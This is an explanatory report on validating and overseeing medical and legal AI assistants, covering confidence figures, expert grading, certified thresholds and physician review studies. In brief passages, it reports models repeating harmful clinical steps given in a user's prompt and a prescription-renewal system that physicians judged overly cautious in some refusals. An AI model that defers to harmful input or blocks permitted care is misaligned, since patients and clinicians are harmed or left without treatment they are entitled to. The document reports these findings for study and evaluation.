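The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

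Stand-alone systems include those that assess people for credit. A general chatbot that answers a saver's question about moving a pension would usually fall outside the high-risk rules. Bürger, Besouw and colleagues (2026) note in *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* that many healthcare applications count as high-risk. If the law treats a dosing assistant as part of a regulated medical product, the later date would probably apply.

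### Whether checklists improve reporting and decisions

Huo and colleagues reviewed 137 studies of medical chatbots from the first year after ChatGPT's release. Fewer than 40% gave key details such as when the questions were asked or the number of chat sessions. They cite research showing that reporting improved after earlier guidelines came out. Comparisons over time can't show that the guidelines caused the improvement, because journals may have become stricter for other reasons.

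Researchers may not follow a published checklist. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney medicine and found that many omitted details of the prompts and few discussed how doctors would use the system in practice. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* found similar weaknesses in radiology. TRIPOD-LLM came out in January 2025, so some of the kidney studies may predate it.

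The original TRIPOD guideline dates from 2015, yet *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that machine-learning studies followed the guidelines less closely than conventional ones. The longer checklist used for machine learning may explain part of the difference. Gallifant and colleagues want journals to enforce TRIPOD-LLM during peer review, which would probably improve reporting more than just publishing the guideline.

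Better reporting also doesn't guarantee better decisions. A hospital that sees 56% beside "adjusted doses" has good reason to restrict the assistant, but research on these guidelines measures what authors write, not what hospitals or doctors then do.

A developer can meet a threshold without showing that its model is reliable. If the required agreement score is 0.80, the developer could choose questions that are easy to mark and leave out difficult patients. Caban points out that assessors can agree perfectly about a test that measures the wrong thing. A hospital could guard against these problems by having its own pharmacists choose some of the questions and re-mark a sample of the stored answers.

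The people who ask the questions seldom see this information. Authors submit TRIPOD-LLM and CHART forms to journals, and the EU's instructions for use go to the organisation that uses the system. A doctor who asks about a dose may see only the dose and "90% confident".

Showing the doctor all ten rows of the checklist probably wouldn't help much. In experiments with PaperTrail and in those by Villavicencio and colleagues, people didn't check or correct answers more when they saw more detailed displays.

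A layered report would give each reader a different amount of detail. The developer would keep the full record, the hospital would get the checklist, and the doctor would see a line or two about the question at hand. Medicines in the EU similarly come with a technical summary for professionals and a leaflet for patients.

CHART's shorter checklist for abstracts includes how well the chatbot's answers matched the reference standard, but omits the item on harmful answers. This omission is important because the abstract is the part of a study that busy doctors are most likely to read.

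For the cefepime question, the short version could read: "Not tested in patients whose kidneys have stopped working. Check this dose with a pharmacist." For a question about what cefepime treats, it could read: "Right on 291 of 300 drug-fact questions in September 2026." Both notes leave out parts of the full checklist, but they give the doctor more useful information than "92% accurate" does.

To show the right note, the assistant needs to ask about kidney function before it recommends a dose. Otherwise, if the doctor doesn't mention the patient's kidneys, it might treat the question as one about a standard dose and display the 94% accuracy for those. A hospital could test the notes by giving some doctors the short version and others only "92% accurate", then counting the wrong doses each group accepts and the correct doses it rejects.

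## Validating answers and confidence figures in the field of use

The developer of the imaginary drug assistant had not tested it on patients whose kidneys had stopped working. A doctor can learn this from a note beside the dose, but only a new test can show how good the assistant's doses are for such patients. Domain validation means testing answers and confidence figures with the questions, users and conditions of the intended use. For the hospital, this would take seven steps.

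| Step | What the hospital would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the use and its harms | Limit the assistant to antibiotic doses for adult inpatients, and list the harms, including overdoses, doses too low to work and missing warnings |
| 2. Collect representative questions | Use questions that doctors really typed, including some that leave out kidney function |
| 3. Have experts set the standard | Ask pharmacists to write down acceptable doses independently, before they see the assistant's |
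| 4. Test the answers | Count errors by severity, separately for each type of patient |
| 5. Test the confidence figure | Check how often answers marked 90% are right, and whether wrong answers get lower marks |
| 6. Test with real users | Compare what doctors prescribe with and without the assistant |
| 7. Monitor after release | Keep grading a sample of answers, and repeat the tests when the model, prompt or patients change |

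### Why results from another field don't transfer

A model can be accurate and well calibrated on one kind of task and fail at a similar one. In Sánchez's test, GPT-5.6 Sol read charts and tables almost perfectly, and its confidence matched its accuracy. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested it and nine other models on 161 questions about images that biotechnology researchers interpret at work, such as gel blots and plots of cell populations. The two best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, were each right only 26.5% of the time.

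Lau and colleagues asked nine models to rate their confidence in their answers from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "likely correct". The ratings were far too high. Among answers rated 4 or 5, even the best model was right only 30% of the time. The ratings still carried some information about which answers were better. In the seven models that gave enough lower ratings for a comparison, high-confidence answers were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the rest.

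Results for one version of a product also don't transfer to another. When the models could run code to crop, enlarge and measure the images, Claude Opus 5's accuracy rose from 24.4% to 65.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 49.1% with one software package and 40.4% with another, while GLM-4.6V's accuracy fell slightly. Lau and colleagues report confidence ratings only for models without tools, so it is unknown whether the ratings are equally bad with tools. A hospital that tests a model alone and then connects it to a drug reference has to test it again.

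In medicine, standard tests of language models may use the wrong questions. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites research showing that these tests contain too few questions of the kind patients ask. Users also sometimes include their own mistaken ideas in a question, and a test made only of neutral questions would miss the errors this can cause. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), researchers gave 21 models clinical reasoning that contained harmful next steps. GPT-5, set to reason at length, repeated 37.7% of the steps that could cause severe harm and 25.9% of those that could cause death.

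Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, recommend collecting real questions with their messy phrasing, then adding questions from experts to cover rare dangers. They fix the test set before each round of testing and keep it private so that developers can't tune their models to it. Their company sells evaluations and has tried the method only on news reporting, but these precautions would make sense for a hospital too. If the hospital includes extra questions about kidney failure, it should report those results separately, because overall accuracy will no longer reflect its usual mix of patients.

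### Defining harm in medical advice

Counting wrong answers doesn't show how much harm they could do. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) define harm by the actions that a model recommends or leaves out. They turned written questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford into 100 cases, changing details to protect patients. They then listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. They have since updated the study with models from 2026.

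Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9 according to whether its benefits outweighed its harms. A model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. Ratings of 4 to 6 count as uncertain. An error is severe only if all three physicians rated the action 1 or all three rated it 9.

One case concerned a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer who had reacted badly to an infusion of the drug nivolumab and was due for another in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. The study gives Gemini's response as an example of a weaker answer.

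Across 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Recommending nothing would have produced a severe error in 37% of cases, so even the worst model made severe errors less often than giving no advice would have. This comparison is less reassuring for a doctor who could ask a specialist instead.

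These percentages don't predict how many patients would come to harm. The cases were outpatient problems, and a doctor might notice a missing step. The grading program was also strict, and often counted an action as missing if the model implied it without stating it. But requiring all three physicians to agree makes the count of severe errors lower than a majority rule would.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a confidence figure on each recommendation can't reveal. Suppose the assistant gives the right cefepime dose but doesn't tell the doctor to watch for confusion, a sign that the drug is building up. "95% confident" beside the dose could be accurate, but the missing warning would still put the patient at risk. Validation therefore has to check each answer against a list of what it should contain.

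Wu and colleagues' article gives the range of error rates but not each model's rate. In *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (2026), Phull, Doximity's chief medical officer, reports that the company's own tool beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on the test, but gives no scores.

*MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a separate test from the clinical software company Cortico, covers newer models and uses 900 synthetic patients. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 69.2, but these differences are too small to rank them. Llama 3.1 8B scored −116.6, worse than a rule that escalates every patient. These scores can't be converted into Wu and colleagues' error rates.

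### Checking legal citations

A legal answer can be wrong even when every source in it is real. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, tested long research reports on 72 questions of Chinese law. They checked whether each cited law or case existed, whether the report described it faithfully, and whether it supported the claim beside it. The trust score for a citation is the product of its three scores:

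$$\text{trust} = \text{existence} \times \text{fidelity} \times \text{applicability}$$

A citation that scores 1 for existence and fidelity but 0.5 for applicability gets 0.5 overall. A lawyer who checked only whether each source existed would have caught the invented decisions in *Mata v. Avianca* but missed a real decision that didn't support the argument.

Giving a model more sources made its reports better supported but its citations less reliable. When Li and colleagues let Qwen3.6 Plus search for cases as well as laws, its score for supporting evidence rose from 0.343 to 0.486, while its average trust score fell from 0.795 to 0.743. Across all its reports, the model cited 4 cases when it had no search tools and 146 once it could search for them, which gave it more chances to misuse one.

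A system can also get a high trust score by citing little. A legal product called Farui had the highest trust score, 0.913, but its reports covered less than half of the required issues and offered almost no supporting evidence. A report with no citations would get a perfect 1. Law firms would have to set separate minimums for coverage and trust, and test with their own country's law.

### When the experts are wrong or disagree

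Every figure from a validation test depends on the answers the experts marked as right. Lau and colleagues cite an audit that estimated that 29% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had untrustworthy reference answers. A model that answered all of those questions correctly could be marked wrong on many of them.

Lau and colleagues had a second expert, and often a third, answer each VIALS question without seeing the first expert's answer. They kept a question only if the experts agreed or later reached a consensus. This makes the answers more dependable, but it removes questions that experts can't settle, where a model should express doubt in practice.

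Some questions have no single right answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages. Each psychiatrist rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight scales, for qualities such as correctness, empathy and potential for harm. They had first trained together for 90 minutes on how to use the scales.

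The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is the variation due to some raters being stricter than others, and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the remaining variation. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists' values ranged from 0.087 to 0.295.

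The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a chatbot was clear about its limits. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 because they didn't remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that the second gave a 4. More training on the scales probably wouldn't remove this disagreement, because it is about what chatbots ought to do.

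When responses are much alike, raters have little real difference to detect, so low coefficients can exaggerate their disagreement. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) reports near-zero and even negative values for the models on which its four raters agreed most. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study typically differed from their average rating by about half a point, which is modest for most of the qualities but doesn't explain away the dispute about limits.

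Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Their figures mostly support this. The average deviation was 0.598 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for those about ADHD, but it was slightly higher, at 0.602, for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The differences are small, but the psychiatrists didn't agree more when the stakes were higher.

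Adding experts makes the average rating more stable. If one expert's ratings have an ICC of $r$, the average of $k$ experts has a reliability of

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

For all the psychiatrists' ratings together, $r$ was 0.269, which gives 0.52 for the average of three experts, and reaching 0.80 would take 11 experts. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of AI counselling in Japanese, found a similar pattern among 15 experts, with values between 0.03 and 0.26 for a single expert and up to 0.84 for their average.

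A stable average of expert ratings can still be a poor standard. If half the experts give a response a 2 and half give it a 4, the average will stay close to 3 no matter how many experts take part, even though none of them gave it a 3.

Experts agree more when the question is narrower. The physicians in Wu and colleagues' study rated single actions, and all three ratings fell within two points of each other for 95.5% of the actions they judged appropriate or inappropriate. That percentage isn't corrected for chance, so it can't be compared directly with an ICC. Still, a hospital would probably get more agreement by asking experts whether an answer should tell the user to call a crisis line than by asking them to rate the answer's safety.

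If narrower questions don't settle a dispute, someone has to choose a rule for combining the experts' verdicts. Goldfarb and colleagues refer such cases to a larger panel and, if that fails, take a majority vote. The choice of rule can determine whether a confidence figure looks accurate. Suppose a chatbot marks 100 answers "90% confident". All three experts accept 60 of them, exactly two accept another 30, and at most one accepts the last 10. By majority vote, 90 answers are right, which matches the stated confidence exactly. If all three experts must accept an answer, only 60 are right.

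Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping the experts' ratings separate. A hospital could then report the result under each expert's standard, or reject any answer that one expert considers dangerous. It should choose the rule before seeing the results, so that it can't pick whichever rule makes the chatbot look best.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study in which different models' scores agreed barely better than chance. Models do much better when they only have to compare an answer with an expert's. In VIALS, the automatic judge matched human graders in 99.9% of 4,685 comparisons. But such a judge repeats any mistake in the expert's answer.

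### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Once the hospital has graded local answers, it can look for a confidence threshold above which doctors may accept answers without a pharmacist's review. Suppose it wants at most 10% of the accepted answers to be wrong. It finds $k$ errors among $n$ graded answers above the threshold. It then asks how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were $\tau$, here 10%:

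$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\,\tau^{j}(1-\tau)^{n-j}$$

| Graded answers above the threshold | Errors | Chance of so few errors if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 6% |
| 200 | 10 | 0.8% |
| 400 | 20 | 0.02% |

All three rows have an observed error rate of 5%, but the first result could too easily be due to luck. If the hospital chose the threshold in advance and wanted to be 95% sure, the second and third rows would be good enough.

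Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one makes a lucky pass more likely. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) allows for this by dividing the permitted 5% risk among 100 candidate thresholds, or 0.05% each. It then keeps the lowest threshold that passes, because that one accepts the most answers. By the formula above, only the last row would pass at 0.05%, though the paper uses slightly different formulas.

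This method was tested on medical image questions with five open models of modest size. Nine scoring methods, some trained on everyday photographs, supplied the confidence scores. With an error tolerance of 20% and one guarantee covering all five models, the best scoring method certified only 11.5% of the answers about X-rays and other scans, and none of those about pathology images. A hospital would normally use one model, and for each of the three most accurate models, the best scoring method certified about half of the answers about scans.

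A hospital can also use local labels to retrain the program that produces the confidence score. With 1,000 graded questions about scans, using half for retraining and half to set the threshold raised the share of answers certified from 6.8% to 37.6% across the five models. But retraining leaves fewer labels for the threshold. For one model with 500 graded questions, using them all to set the threshold certified 48.7% of answers, compared with 5.1% after retraining. A hospital with few labels and a fairly good confidence score should therefore set the threshold first.

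Simpler thresholds often let through too many errors. Accepting every answer with a score of at least 0.8 gave an error rate above 20% in 12 of the 28 cases where it accepted anything. Thresholds chosen by their observed error rate, without allowing for chance, exceeded the limit in 14 of 36 cases. The certified thresholds exceeded it in 1 of 20.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose a tolerance of one wrong answer in five (20%) as an illustration, but that would be far too high for drug doses. At 10%, they could not certify any answers across the five models together, and at 5% they certified nothing at all. More accurate models would do better, but the number of graded answers would still limit what a hospital could prove. Even with no errors, certifying a 1% error rate at a single threshold chosen in advance takes about 300 graded answers above that threshold.

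### Why the guarantee fails when questions change

The guarantee holds only if new questions are exchangeable with the graded ones, as if someone had shuffled them all together and picked the graded ones at random. It also applies only to the accepted answers as a group, not to each individual answer.

The imaginary drug assistant shows how this can go wrong. In its developer's test, 380 of the 400 answers marked 90% or higher were right, as in the last row of the table. A 90% threshold would therefore meet the error limit at a hospital whose questions matched the test. But of these 400 answers, 8 of the 20 adjusted doses were wrong, compared with 12 of the other 380 answers. On a kidney ward where adjusted doses made up 70% of the accepted answers, the same model and threshold would give an error rate of about 29%, almost three times the limit.

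Closely related questions can also make the guarantee look stronger than it is. The set of scans had almost 12 questions per image, and the researchers put questions about the same image in both the calibration and the test halves. Their main results therefore apply to new questions about images already used in calibration. When they treated each image as a single unit, none of the scores trained elsewhere could certify any answers for any of the five models. For the same reason, the hospital would learn less from 400 questions about 40 patients than from 400 questions about 400 patients.

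### Testing with the people who will use it

A model that passes every test so far may still fail to help its users. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and asked them what condition might be responsible and what to do about it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

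| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people using a model did no better than the control group on either question. The models could identify the conditions, so the researchers attribute the failure to the way people and models interacted. Tests with simulated patients didn't reveal the problem in advance, so a developer can't simply replace users with another language model in testing.

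These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, so 34.5% is not a reliable estimate for current chatbots. But the gap between the rows shows that any confidence figure a developer has tested only on complete, well-written cases could be accurate for the model's answers in those tests and still greatly overstate the chance that a user will reach the right conclusion.

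Professionals may benefit more. Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians write plans for six cases each, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they chose. The physicians wrote better plans on average when they had access to AI. Yet they often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made, and they scored lower than many AI systems working alone. The study differed from Bean and colleagues' in its models and tasks as well as its participants, so medical training may not be the only reason for the better result. Neither study tested a confidence figure, so the hospital would also need to compare doctors who see the figure with doctors who don't.

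### Monitoring after release

Patients, drug guidance and models all change after a test ends. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes logging each exchange between an expert and an AI system in a standard form. The record includes the task, the recommendation and its reasons, how serious a mistake would be, and whether the expert overrode the system. A language model also scores whether the recommendation follows the organisation's policy and whether evidence supports the reasons.

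In an invented example, an AI system recommends rejecting a mortgage application because the applicant has a short employment history. The recommendation follows the bank's policy, but research shows that a short history predicts default poorly when income is stable. A low evidence score flags the case, and the loan officer overrides the system. If many similar cases got low scores, the bank would know which kind of recommendation to investigate. The proposal is still a concept, and nobody has yet shown that low scores predict bad outcomes.

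Counting overrides misses errors that experts accept, so the hospital also needs to grade a random sample of answers. Suppose the usual error rate is 5% and pharmacists grade 100 answers a month. If the hospital investigates whenever they find 10 or more errors in a month, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the hospital will have only a 55% chance of noticing in any given month. A random sample may also include very few answers about patients with kidney failure, so the pharmacists should grade extra answers about them and track those errors separately.

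## Oversight by experts: what reviewers catch and what they miss

The pharmacists who grade a monthly sample of the drug assistant's answers can warn the hospital that the assistant is getting worse, but a doctor may have acted on an answer before they read it. The doctor on the night shift is also an expert, and may notice earlier that a cefepime dose looks wrong. A pharmacist could also approve every dose before the doctor sees it, or check only the doses that the assistant refers for review.

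### Four ways to involve an expert

| Arrangement | What it can prevent | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The expert is the user | Errors that the expert recognises before acting | Errors that the expert finds convincing |
| An expert approves each answer before release | Errors that the user wouldn't recognise but the reviewer does | Errors that the reviewer misses |
| An expert sees only referred cases | Errors in the referred answers that the expert recognises | Every error in the answers that the system doesn't refer |
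| An expert audits a sample afterwards | Repeats of an error, once someone has found and fixed its cause | The first harm, and rare errors that the sample doesn't include |

Most research covers experts' decisions rather than what happens to patients afterwards. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 88 concerned diagnosis and only 26 concerned treatment. Four of the treatment studies measured patients' clinical outcomes.

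Some clinics already use a language model to draft replies to patients' messages, and a clinician edits and approves each reply before it is sent. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. Approval also takes time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 primary care replies in which physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading, took no less time to reply and sent longer messages. Clinicians' edits suggest that they read the drafts, but don't show how many errors they caught.

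*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a design that gives the reviewer more control. A chatbot interviews an actor playing a patient but may not give individual medical advice. A primary care physician, who doesn't have to be present for the interview, later reads the chatbot's notes and decides which diagnosis and plan to authorise. The physician therefore depends on the chatbot to have asked the right questions. If it never asked about dialysis, the physician might see no reason in the notes to doubt a standard cefepime dose.

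### A prescription pilot in Utah

Utah is trying out approval, referral and auditing in a single programme. Since January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has assessed requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. It can't start patients on new drugs or change their treatment plans. According to the Utah Department of Commerce (2026), it must pass a case to a physician if the case is complex, falls outside the guidelines or involves conflicting information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the first phase.

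Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They also agreed with 69% of its decisions not to renew and called the rest overly cautious.

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
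| System recommended renewal | 66 | 6 (wanted more information) |
| System did not recommend renewal | 19 | 9 (found it overly cautious) |

Because physicians reviewed every case, these results also suggest what referral alone would have missed. About 6 in 100 patients would have had a prescription renewed without extra information that a physician wanted, though a second physician who reviewed those cases usually thought the information unnecessary. In about 2 in 100 requests, neither physician found the renewal appropriate.

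That last number probably makes the system look better than it is. The second physician saw only the renewals the first had questioned, so nobody rechecked the ones the first had approved. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small, though the state has started an independent review.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would avoid some of the 9 referrals that physicians found unnecessary, but it could also approve some of the 19 requests that they agreed should be stopped. The company would have to test the new setting to know how many of each it would approve.

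In the second phase, physicians will review decisions afterwards, when patients would already have their drugs. Fierce Healthcare reports that they will check a 10% sample, whereas Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, says they will review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. The difference matters for rare errors. If a mistake affects 1 renewal in 100, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no examples, while a review of 1,000 would include about ten on average.

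### A trial with planted errors

When the expert is the user, there may be no one else to check the answer. Qazi and colleagues tested how well physicians do this checking in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources.

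The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to see GPT-4o's original recommendations and the other half to see recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They assessed the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Original advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
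|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The preprint gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points for the fall in the reasoning score. That fall is an average over six cases, three of which had no planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the fall on the other three was about 28 points.

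Participants could choose whether to consult GPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of them in both groups did. The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the training helped. But it shows that physicians with this training can still do much worse when the advice is wrong.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in a reply that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, not automation bias in particular. The objection is fair, because a physician who read the same errors in a colleague's notes might have made the same mistakes. Some of the physicians in the trial may also have checked the advice carefully and still found the wrong diagnosis convincing.

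A trial could separate the two explanations by giving correct advice to some physicians and wrong advice to others, then telling half of each group that the advice came from ChatGPT and the other half that it came from a colleague. If wrong advice lowered scores by 14 points under ChatGPT's name and by 10 under the colleague's, the wrong information would account for 10 points of the drop and the belief that it came from ChatGPT for the other 4. Records of what the physicians looked up would show whether those who were told the advice came from ChatGPT also checked it less.

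The trial would need a group without advice as well. In the 2025 trial, the comparison group had GPT-4o's help, so the gap combines the harm of wrong advice with any benefit of right advice. If physicians working alone would have scored 80%, for example, right advice would have added about 5 points and the planted errors would have removed about 7. (These are unadjusted scores, which differ by 11.6 points.)

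The remedy depends on why physicians accept a wrong diagnosis. Warning them about AI would do little if they are just as likely to believe a plausible error from anyone. An independent second source could help whether or not the problem is specific to AI.

Experts can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through similar cases with or without a language model. The physicians' median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

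### When physicians trust a label over their own results

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians notice when an AI system's advice doesn't fit what happens to their patients. In two experiments, 223 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

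The labels were unrelated to whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled barely sensitive | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
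| Drug works: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Drug works: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Drug is useless: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Drug is useless: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the false label look true. They gave the drug more often to the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of those patients would have recovered on average, compared with 48% of the others. To notice that the label was false, a physician had to compare treated patients across the two groups. The "highly sensitive" group also had few untreated patients for comparison, about three out of 30.

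This can't explain the second experiment, where both groups recovered at the same rate. On average, physicians left about 19 of the 30 "barely sensitive" patients untreated, and those patients did as well as the rest. The physicians still rated the useless drug at 47.2 for that group.

Vinas and colleagues detected no link between how reliable physicians thought the AI was and how often they followed its labels, though they measured this only in the first experiment. In their earlier study with anonymous internet users, they did not describe the labels as coming from AI, and participants made the same kinds of mistake. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's point, since a wrong label seems to mislead people even when AI is not mentioned.

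The setting was artificial, since physicians in practice know something about a disease and can read the patient's history. The physicians in the study weren't told whether anyone had validated the system, and trusting an established classification over a few dozen cases is often sensible. But the feedback was faster and clearer than a hospital could provide. If a drug assistant systematically recommends too little cefepime for one type of patient, doctors on a ward may never notice. An audit that compares outcomes across many patients is more likely to find the pattern.

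### How the format of advice affects what experts catch

How a system presents a wrong answer affects whether an expert rejects it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

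| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first on list) | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also correct. For the list, "followed" means that the radiologist gave the first diagnosis on it.

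Radiologists were least likely to reject errors when the model gave a list of five diagnoses, even though doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options makes the list seem complete to readers. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the correct one was further down the list, so some radiologists passed over a correct answer they had been shown.

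The paper's figures don't clearly support its conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. Some of the 12.2-point gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Among cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. A separate analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice still favoured the reasoning. GPT-4 made only four to seven errors per format, so a few unusual cases could have strongly influenced the results.

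In another experiment, AI explanations did not clearly help physicians, and they hurt laypeople's accuracy when the AI was wrong. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in which physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin conditions from images. When the AI was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% without one. Wrong explanations misled physicians less. Physicians' overall accuracy rose by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

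The timing of an AI suggestion matters too. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnoses and late ones barely helped. Both findings make sense if people follow early advice more, whether it is right or wrong.

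A reviewer whose job is to catch errors should usually judge the case before seeing the assistant's answer. A pharmacist, for example, would work out a cefepime dose from the patient's records, then compare it with the assistant's. This takes nearly as long as answering the question without the assistant, so a hospital could do it only for some answers.

### Which number to improve first

Suppose the drug assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong. It refers the 1,000 answers with the lowest confidence figures to pharmacists, and these include 300 of the errors. The pharmacists correct 80% of those 300 errors, or 240. That leaves 260 errors, including 200 in answers that no pharmacist reviewed and 60 that a pharmacist reviewed but didn't catch.

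If $r$ is the share of errors that the assistant refers and $s$ is the share of those that reviewers correct, the number left is

$$500\,(1 - r s)$$

Here $r = 0.6$ and $s = 0.8$. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

| Change | Errors left |
|---|---|
| None | 260 |
| Pharmacists correct 90% of the errors they see | 230 |
| The assistant refers 70% of the errors | 220 |
| Pharmacists correct every error they see | 200 |
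| The assistant makes half as many errors, with the same $r$ and $s$ | 130 |
| The assistant refers every error | 100 |

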